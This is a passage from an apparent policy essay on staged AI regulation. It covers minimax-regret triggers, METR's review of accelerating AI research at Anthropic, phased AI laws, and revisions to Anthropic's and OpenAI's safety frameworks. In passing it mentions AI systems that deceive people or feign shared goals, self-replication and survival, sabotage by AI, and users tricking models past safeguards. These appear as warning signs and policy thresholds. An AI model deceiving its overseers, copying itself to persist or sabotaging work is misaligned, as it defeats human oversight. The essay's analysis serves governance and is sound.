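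METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a combined index of benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times when other developers' models were included.

The interval matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk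 of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold, in which case the August report failed to signal the crossing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models included. A trigger that relies on public releases is therefore delayed further by the time a company uses a model before releasing it.

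The public also has to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, arguing that Anthropic's reason for not publishing the material does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asking for it by 11 December.

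Byrne's argument is a good one, although confidential material can leak. A workable arrangement would give a public body the legal right to see the data but require it to keep the details secret and publish only whether the trigger had been met. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, which shows that publishing only the result is possible. But its access depended on Anthropic's permission. Dutch planners can read the water level at den Oever even if someone objects, whereas a company that must agree to each inspection can stop the signpost from working just when it matters. A signal must also convince the people who have to act on it, and secret evidence does this poorly.

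The data would also have to arrive regularly. METR published its work twelve weeks after starting it, which is close to the three-month detection delay in the example. At twice the old rate, twelve weeks bring almost as much progress as half a year did before, so yearly assessments would be far too infrequent.

Although a measure of speed has no maximum, scores on the tests it relies on can reach a ceiling. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. It recommended indicators that would give earlier warning, and noted that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A trigger set at full automation could therefore miss much of the danger.

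### Triggers based on forecasts

When observation can't give enough warning, a planner can act on a forecast instead. The trigger might be a 20% chance that systems will reach the danger level within 18 months. Anthropic's policy already allows for this, since its threshold covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

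The best argument for basing triggers on forecasts is that triggers based on observations already assume a forecast. A trigger of 20 hours is right only if the horizon keeps doubling every six months. If the doubling time falls to three months, a forecast-based trigger can drop to 2.5 hours as soon as forecasters notice the change, while a fixed 20-hour trigger would fire dangerously late.

The objection to forecast-based triggers is that people turn to minimax regret because they cannot agree on forecasts, and such a trigger revives that disagreement just when they need to act. Recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In May 2026, users of the prediction site Manifold gave a 4% chance, in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year. It did so four months later. In January, Cotra had expected a time horizon of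 about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and within weeks found this much too conservative. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A trigger that relied on any of these forecasts would have gone off late. Forecasts are also easier to manipulate than measurements, since a government that dislikes one can look for another forecaster.

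Minimax regret is a way to set the trigger without settling the forecast. Suppose one camp expects a doubling time of six months, another expects three, and the delay is 18 months. If the trigger is at 20 hours and the second camp is right, the restriction comes nine months late. If it is at 2.5 hours and the first camp is right, the restriction comes 18 months early. If everyone agrees that a month late is twice as bad as a month early, both triggers have a maximum regret equal to 18 early months. A trigger at about 7 hours would be nine months early if the first camp is right and four and a half months late if the second is, so its maximum regret is 9 early months. If a late month were ten times as bad as an early one, the best trigger would be about 3.5 hours.

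The camps still have to agree on which doubling times to list and how bad it is to be late, and the calculation assumes that each extra month of delay does equal damage. If a restriction that came even one month late were useless, they would have to plan for the fastest growth on the list. But they could settle all of this when they adopt the plan, before anyone knows which camp the trigger will favour. Forecasts could still trigger cheap preparations, where a mistake would do little harm.

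## AI laws and proposals that come in stages

Several recent proposals would have governments take limited action on AI now and do more later, and some laws already phase in their requirements. To judge a staged policy, we need to know what happens now, what would change it, and what makes the later step happen. The last is usually the weakest part, and without it even a well-timed trigger has no effect.

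### Building the capacity to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building their ability to regulate it well later. The strategy is "radical" because governments would spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on keeping their options open.

They make four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. Third, a technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight. Fourth, the institutions for that oversight will take years to build.

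The fourth assumption is the reason to build capacity before anyone is certain of the danger. It takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. A government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response, and may then regulate harshly and badly. Preparation also benefits opponents of regulation, because a government that can act quickly can wait longer before it regulates.

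Most of the proposed measures provide information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report sensitive details privately to a government office. Auditors would later check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of retaliation, even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would also test models, help protect them from theft, and hire more technical experts than they currently need. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be small. One proposed US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

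The government abandoned that rule after President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Even a small preparatory step may therefore not survive a change of administration, and the larger later step is more at risk. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, gave only a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current presidential term, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The AI Futures Project has since predicted a much earlier arrival, but even that forecast leaves a fair chance that another president will have to act.

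Winter and Bullock would move to stronger regulation once it became clear that AI posed an intolerable risk to public safety or national security. They don't say what evidence would make this clear, but they suggest that regulators could write rules that take effect when a specified condition occurs. Bullock (2026) restates the argument in a short article, and one reader replied that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Another reader pointed to a recent Supreme Court ruling that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder for the agency to build expert staff.

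The strategy also leaves out some powers that a later step might need. Winter and Bullock decline to recommend broader emergency powers because governments could abuse them. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The precaution is sensible, but a severe restriction might then have to wait for a new law, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

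In the earlier two-state example, the full staged plan had a maximum regret of 15. The plan "prepare, never restrict" had a maximum regret of 75, which is worse than the 60 for restricting AI immediately. Radical optionality covers the preparation that the staged plan and "prepare, never restrict" share, but it leaves to others the decisions that determine which of the two a government follows.

This also limits the case for spending. Winter and Bullock argue that a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost of a measure many times over. Minimax regret supports heavy spending too, since the full staged plan could cost up to 45 more in both states and still have a lower maximum regret than immediate restriction. But if nobody will take the later step, preparation has a higher maximum regret than immediate restriction even without the extra spending.

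### Resilience without a trigger

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes a strategy that relies less on a later decision. Frelinger and Mueller worry that a race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could itself lead to war if each state expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

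Under this proposal, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. The proposal is modelled on the Cold War, when similar developments stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, while keeping as many long-term options open as possible.

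Resilience that is already in place works even if the warning never comes. In the earlier example with fast danger, the staged plan had a payoff of only 10 when the danger came too fast for the trigger, and its maximum regret was 70. Suppose resilience raised that payoff to 25 and lowered the payoff in each of the other two states by 3. The plan's maximum regret would fall to 55, again lower than that of immediate restriction.

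Resilience works only against dangers that a country can withstand. It may limit the damage from a cyberattack or a military crisis, but it would do little against an AI system that nobody could control. Some countermeasures could also alarm a rival and intensify the race.

### Fast development, then a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) would put the pause near the end of development. He compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease, where waiting for a safer operation makes sense but patients die while they wait.

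The model counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live without AGI and 1,400 if AGI succeeds and medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A failed launch kills everyone. Write p₀ for the risk of failure if AGI were launched today, r for the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ for the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In the simplest version with safety progress, the best time to wait is:

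t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Otherwise, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. The wait is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

A later version divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow as they run out of easier problems.

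*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a scenario in which AGI is five years away. Safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until AGI arrives. The annual rate is then 70% for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The last column of the table is calculated from these rates.

| Risk if launched today | Best pause once AGI is ready | Risk left at launch |
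|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | 3% |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 8% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 15% |
| 80% | 3.0 years | 21% |

The pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years end exactly when safety progress slows down. If developers could also speed up Phase 1, the best launch date at a 20% risk would be 3.7 years earlier than the scenario's default date for AGI. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers would reach AGI as soon as possible and use 1.3 years of the time saved for a longer pause.

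These results depend heavily on the initial risk, which people cannot agree on. The risks at launch are also very high. In an online discussion titled *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is “acceptable”*, a critic observed that with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the launch date in the simple model arrives while the risk is still 32%. The formula above gives the same figure. Anyone who also cares about future generations would want a much lower risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work and says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

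Another version is a fully staged strategy, in which the planner doesn't know the initial risk but can test the system as safety work progresses. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. Under the best policy, the planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

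A company that is ahead of its competitors could use its lead to pause, but Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. That might cover the pause of 3.6 months but not the one of 1.3 years. A government could impose a longer pause, but it might never end. When the launch date arrives, officials may prefer to wait a little longer, and again at every later date. This can happen even if nobody's preferences change, because each new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons for delay. The British grid method could similarly postpone construction year after year.

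Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would be more useful. A false alarm can therefore make a staged plan less likely to work the next time.

### Objections from both directions

Some critics of waiting want strict limits now because they doubt that anyone will be able to impose them later. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If knowledge and hardware spread in the meantime, a later ban would have to cover much more.

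Forethought does not argue for a ban but supports part of this reasoning. It expects that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world will probably last until it happens, and that by then only crude emergency measures will be available. A reader of *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball on Hyperdimensional, suggested that growing polarisation may make policies harder to pass as it becomes clearer which ones are wise.

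Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty against frontier AI, or a moratorium on building data centres, has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the overall danger, since research would continue in authoritarian states and advanced AI might prevent a war or pandemic. Their first point is a reason to leave a ban out of the options being compared, so that regret isn't measured against an impossible option. It does not show that a ban would be wrong if governments could agree on one.

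Critics on the other side fear that preparation will lead to regulation. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Truth on the Market, 2026) accepts that AI is risky but warns against giving policymakers a general tool for controlling it without asking where each risk arises. Ball similarly warns about rules that are hard to undo, because public policy locks in the assumptions that particular people made at a particular time, and assumptions about AI go out of date quickly.

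Winter and Bullock agree that rules are hard to change once in place, which is one of their reasons for avoiding strict rules now. They admit that agencies with new powers might use those powers too early. But they consider reporting duties and whistleblower protections hard to abuse, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies closely.

The two-state example allows a rough comparison. If the hardening critics are right, a government that prepares will restrict AI in year three even if AI is benign. The plan's maximum regret is then 55, as after a false alarm, which is still lower than the 60 for immediate restriction. If the other critics are right and a prepared government never manages to restrict AI, the plan's maximum regret is 75, and immediate restriction is better.

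On these payoffs, a closed window weakens the case for a staged plan more than hardening does. Critics who worry about hardening could reply that the payoffs are wrong. If bad regulation had a payoff below 40 for benign AI, making it worse than an immediate restriction, hardening would also defeat the staged plan.

### Models of learning before wide adoption

Economists have studied how quickly regulators should let a technology spread while people are still learning whether it is harmful. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, for example, adoption should be slow at first. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) note in *Robust Technology Regulation* that learning in that model is public and does not depend on what the regulator or the companies do. Delaying adoption therefore seems to have less of a downside than in Gans's model, where people learn by using AI.

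Koh and Sanguanmoo study a laboratory that learns in private. The regulator assigns a probability to the technology being harmful but doesn't know what the laboratory will discover, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything. Development is irreversible. The regulator looks for the rule with the highest guaranteed expected payoff across all the ways the laboratory might learn.

Under the best rule, the laboratory pays a fixed fee at the start and can then develop the technology freely up to a hard quota. This resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test new products within set limits. Because the laboratory pays no further tax below the quota, it responds fully to bad news. It always wants at least as much development as the regulator does, so whenever it chooses to stop, the regulator would want to stop too.

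The quota is for cases where the laboratory wants to continue and the regulator does not. Suppose further development gains 1 for both the laboratory and society if the technology is safe, but if it is harmful, the laboratory loses 2 and society loses 10. The laboratory will continue if it thinks the chance of harm is below 1/3, but the regulator would continue only below 1/11. A long run without accidents could keep the laboratory's estimate between the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a simple tax on each unit of development, this weak optimism can lead to unlimited losses in the worst case. A quota prevents these losses by stopping development however optimistic the laboratory is.

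If the regulator learns too, the best quota changes only as the regulator itself becomes more or less confident that the technology is safe. A regulator without the expertise to learn would have to leave the quota unchanged, even if the technology turned out to be harmless. This supports Winter and Bullock's case for hiring experts early, which should also appeal to companies that want the limits to rise.

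In *Technology Speed Limits*, where time also brings information, the best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up the technology in each period and changes with the regulator's information. The regulator does not need to bind itself to this rule, because no alternative at any later point would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

Other rules can fail this test in several ways. A company may change its behaviour to influence the regulator's next decision. The regulator may rule out the cases that originally justified the rule, or may have no reason left to follow through once the technology has advanced.

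A planner who has no probabilities can't use this approach to avoid the preference reversals that affect minimax regret. The regulator in the model starts with a probability of harm and updates it in the standard way. The worst case covers only what the company privately learns and wants. The speed limit is the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and maximised expected payoff, so agreeing on the limit requires agreeing on the probability of harm. The model also has one regulator whose aims never change, so it doesn't cover a new government with different values.

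The models of Bostrom and of Acemoglu and Lensman use probabilities throughout, while Koh and Sanguanmoo combine a probability of harm with a worst case over the company's learning. Winter and Bullock have no formal model, but their argument for spending relies on expected benefits. Frelinger and Mueller's aim of avoiding disaster on any path is closer to worst-case reasoning, but none of these works uses minimax regret.

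### Four laws and their dates

Some governments have already passed laws that take effect in stages. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | EU AI Act | Bans on certain uses of AI |
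| August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| January 2026 | SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections |
| August 2026 | EU AI Act | The European Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose rules |
| January 2027 | RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| January 2027 | SB 315 | The law takes effect |
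| December 2027 | EU AI Act | Main rules for high-risk uses, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2028 | SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers |
| August 2028 | EU AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

The state laws mostly require companies to disclose information, in line with Winter and Bullock's advice. In Winter and Bullock's view, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the kind of safety document that leading companies had already published voluntarily. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models provide more detail, some of it to the regulator instead of the public. An important gap in SB 53 is that its whistleblower protections for disclosures about catastrophic risk cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks.

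Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Audits are a natural second stage because auditors need a published policy to check a company against.

### Steps set by the calendar

Every step in the table starts on a set date. Nobody has to decide whether AI has become dangerous enough, and a company can't delay an audit by disputing a test result. Once the law has passed, each step takes effect unless somebody acts to stop it. A date is therefore a fairly strong commitment, and it suits preparation worth having in any state of the world.

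But a date stays the same however fast AI progresses. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, about a year and a half before the earliest possible audit. If AI systems' time horizon doubles every six months, it will grow about eightfold in that time. The auditors will examine very different systems from the ones legislators had in mind.

Legislators can also move the date, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028.

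Late standards are a problem and may have justified postponing the rules, but they are not evidence that the systems had become less dangerous. Such delays were also foreseeable when the EU set the original dates in 2024. If legislators would have chosen the same dates after considering that risk, the postponement was a preference reversal. If the standards were delayed more than legislators had allowed for, they had a good reason to reconsider. The EU could have made it easier to judge which case applies by stating at the start what would happen if the standards were late.

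State laws also face a threat from Congress. A 2025 bill included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing almost any law that regulated AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Winter and Bullock object that it would have cancelled state laws without replacing them with a federal law. If it had passed, states could have lost later steps such as the Illinois audits, however firmly they had committed to them.

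### Steps set by evidence

The state laws also contain duties that depend on events. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act. These triggers are fairly easy to enforce because they lead only to a report, but someone still has to decide how to respond to the incident.

The EU AI Act goes further by letting the Commission demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that raises serious concerns. This shortens the decision time because no parliament has to pass a new law first. But the Act does not commit the Commission to taking this later step.

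Evidence-based rules can also stop matching the danger they are meant to track. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock therefore want agencies to write such definitions, because agencies can update them faster. However, an agency can also quickly relax a threshold under pressure, which makes it a weaker commitment than a threshold set in law.

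Ball's own conduct is a small example of an evidence-based commitment that held. Ball opposed SB 1047, arguing that AI models could not yet reason well enough to justify the burden of new rules, and publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. OpenAI then released o1, a model that works through problems step by step. After testing it for a few weeks, Ball concluded that it met this condition, and a year later supported SB 53. Naming the evidence in advance helped. But one writer can change position easily, whereas a government has to overcome opposition from everyone who would lose by the change.

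A law could combine the two approaches by setting a date for the later step and letting evidence cancel it or bring it forward. Suppose officials prepare but then make no decision, perhaps because they can't agree on what the tests mean. If restrictions begin only when officials find a danger, the result is "prepare, never restrict", which has a maximum regret of 75. The maximum regret is 55 if the law instead starts restrictions in year three unless officials find that AI is safe enough.

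The second version puts the burden of proof on those who want to avoid the restriction, so it would cause large losses if AI were benign and officials were slow to say so. It would also give companies a strong reason to supply the evidence that officials need. A later legislature could still repeal the date, but only by voting, whereas under the first version it could abandon the plan by doing nothing.

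## Conditional commitments by AI companies

A company that has promised to act at some threshold can usually change the promise on its own, while a legislature would need a vote. Several AI developers have made such promises, which Karnofsky (2024) calls *if-then commitments*. Under these commitments, a company must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and it will delay deployment if it needs to. The capability is the trigger and the safeguards are the prepared action, so a company that makes such a commitment has adopted a staged strategy.

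Much of the appeal of conditional commitments was that people could accept them without agreeing on forecasts. According to Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), people need only agree that certain situations would call for certain safeguards, whether or not they think those situations are close. By the time it was published, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had released fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar. But the disagreement returns when someone has to decide whether such a situation has arrived, and by then adopting the safeguards means giving something up.

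### Thresholds and exceptions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of the same kinds, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It won't commit to adopting the stricter measures on its own.

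Companies meet the threshold for automated AI research if their models could replace all their research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if they "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9², or 81.

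Anthropic promises to delay its models in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. In the first, it has or will soon have a model beyond the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it must wait until it has matched them. Anthropic does not promise a delay if a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, although it says it would strongly consider one.

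The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by delivering a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This signal comes later than Anthropic's, because Anthropic can act on an expected doubling. OpenAI also counts a superhuman AI researcher as Critical, which could give an earlier warning.

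OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework requires a written safety argument before the release of any model that reaches a "critical capability level". From February 2025, the company said its adoption of these measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

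Clauses like these replace a fixed standard, such as those used in pathways planning, with a comparative one. Under OpenAI's clause, another company's carelessness can change which safeguards are acceptable. The conditions help, but when risk is already high, several companies can each meet them even as their small additions raise the total.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The table lists the main later changes and the reasons Anthropic gave.

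| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Signs that a model can copy itself and survive on its own lead to more tests, instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | At the levels first considered, these abilities don't need the stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 (2.0) | Full assessments at least every six months instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones |
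| May 2025 (2.2) | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees matters little for the dangers in question |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Company plans separated from industry recommendations | A company that pauses alone may leave the least careful developers in front |
| April 2026 (3.1) | The research threshold refers to doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
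| July 2026 (3.4) | The research threshold excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes | The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration |

A company might revise a promise because it has learned something, it has lost an option, its rivals have changed, or its goals have changed. Only the loss of an option can produce the inconsistency that regret theory describes, and only if the company recalculates its regrets from the options that remain. No AI company is known to choose by minimax regret.

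Anthropic made the 2024 changes mostly in response to new information. When it reviewed its first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left some basic techniques out of other rounds, and could not reliably establish the safety margin it had promised. It had learned that its testing rules were hard to follow, but a three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval between tests, and the longer interval can delay detection by another three months.

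The May 2025 change is harder to defend on those grounds. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic applied the security standard for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a model past its safeguards than to steal it. This may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. In its published note, it mentions nothing it had learned since, no lost option and no rival's behaviour. Anthropic did keep to the trigger, adopting the stronger safeguards before it was sure that the model needed them.

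### The end of the unconditional pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) cited in its announcement what it had learned from more than two years of running the policy. The main reason in the policy itself is competition. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The change therefore rests on a forecast about competitors rather than on anything they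 had done. Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, so competition was not a surprise.

The argument also holds only if a lone pause would be very bad. Suppose one developer doesn't know whether its main rival will pause, and its own choice won't affect what the rival does. The payoffs below are illustrative and measure the outcome for society.

| Policy | Payoff if rival pauses | Payoff if rival continues | Regret if rival pauses | Regret if rival continues | Maximum regret |
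|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause regardless | 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Continue regardless | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Pause only if the rival does | 55 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Benchmark | 60 | 20 | | | |

The conditional pause has the lowest maximum regret, even though checking on the rival lowers the payoff slightly in each state. That supports Anthropic's move towards commitments that depend on competitors. If the developer can't check on its rival, only the first two rows are available, and pausing regardless is the better of them. Continuing would be better only if a lone pause had a payoff below −10. Someone who thinks a lone pause would just waste a few months will not accept a payoff that low, while someone who expects a reckless rival to build superintelligence first may put it far lower.

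Anthropic's case only partly resembles that of the developer who promised to pause after a warning. That developer dropped its promise because the benchmark fell, whereas Anthropic says that pausing alone would turn out worse than its earlier policy assumed. If Anthropic really learned this after making its promise, it had a good reason to drop the promise.

The loss of an option might still have played a part. In 2023 Anthropic could have hoped that governments would soon make everyone pause together, and by 2026 it could have stopped expecting that. This would be a preference reversal only if Anthropic would have kept its promise if a joint pause had still been possible, and nothing it has published shows that it would have.

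*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers the conditions that people in 2020 would have set for a pause, such as a model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their goals. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met those conditions, so companies should pause as if they had made the commitment. But nobody did make it, and a list written with hindsight can easily include whatever has happened. Somebody in 2020 might also have assumed that a deceptive model would be far more dangerous than the ones that first behaved this way. Still, the argument shows how easily people get used to a warning sign when they have not written it down beforehand.

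### A threshold that proved hard to define

The two later changes to the research threshold came from discussion of what it should mean, so they are more clarifications than responses to events. The July change made the threshold harder to meet. If AI tools had doubled the speed of research while other causes halved it, Anthropic would no longer count the threshold as crossed. This fits the stated purpose, because progress that isn't speeding up isn't runaway progress. But the people who wrote the change had an interest in a higher threshold, and METR later found it plausible that the company had crossed even the revised one within days. Anthropic's declaration in November is some evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid the threshold altogether.

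OpenAI revised its framework in a similar way. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models in four areas and promised to release only those it rated medium or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version replaced the four ratings with the High and Critical levels, added the clause about competitors, and stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main dangers. OpenAI said it would manage persuasion through its usage rules and other policies instead. That explanation is not evidence that the danger had shrunk, and it points to changed priorities more than to new information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this among the changes.

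The clause about competitors is a response to competition, but it has an advantage over a later rewrite because OpenAI named the event and the conditions before the event happened. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards within those conditions, it will be following its plan, and outsiders can check whether it met the conditions.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic made its declaration in the paperwork for its public share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of this paperwork. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration in its research only afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened once and said it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather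 than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in a document published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model had probably not met the threshold.

New information is the best explanation. METR's assessment had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) mentions the sceptical view that a company selling shares may want to seem close to building something extraordinary. That is a reason for caution about the timing, but METR did not have this motive because it had no shares to sell.

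Expectations are also a better trigger than benchmark results, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research that caused it is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. As Zinner notes, the filing does not say which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR was not free to share the company's forecasts either.

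The trigger's effects are less clear. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and search the logs for threats, test its models' goals, and find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside testers do. Some of this work was already finished. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October. A good staged plan requires early preparation, but a response that was already under way is little evidence that the trigger can make a company do anything burdensome.

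The wording leaves another gap because the outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and its promises to delay apply once it has a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic could have met its threshold through its expected rate of progress without having such a model, in which case these duties would not yet apply. It may not read its policy that way, and it could easily settle the point in the next version. IT之家 reports that Anthropic was considering a revision to keep humans in charge of frontier development, but on 2 December the company still listed version 3.4 as current.

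Critics wanted more than a declaration. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

### Six weeks' delay and a fourteen-day wait

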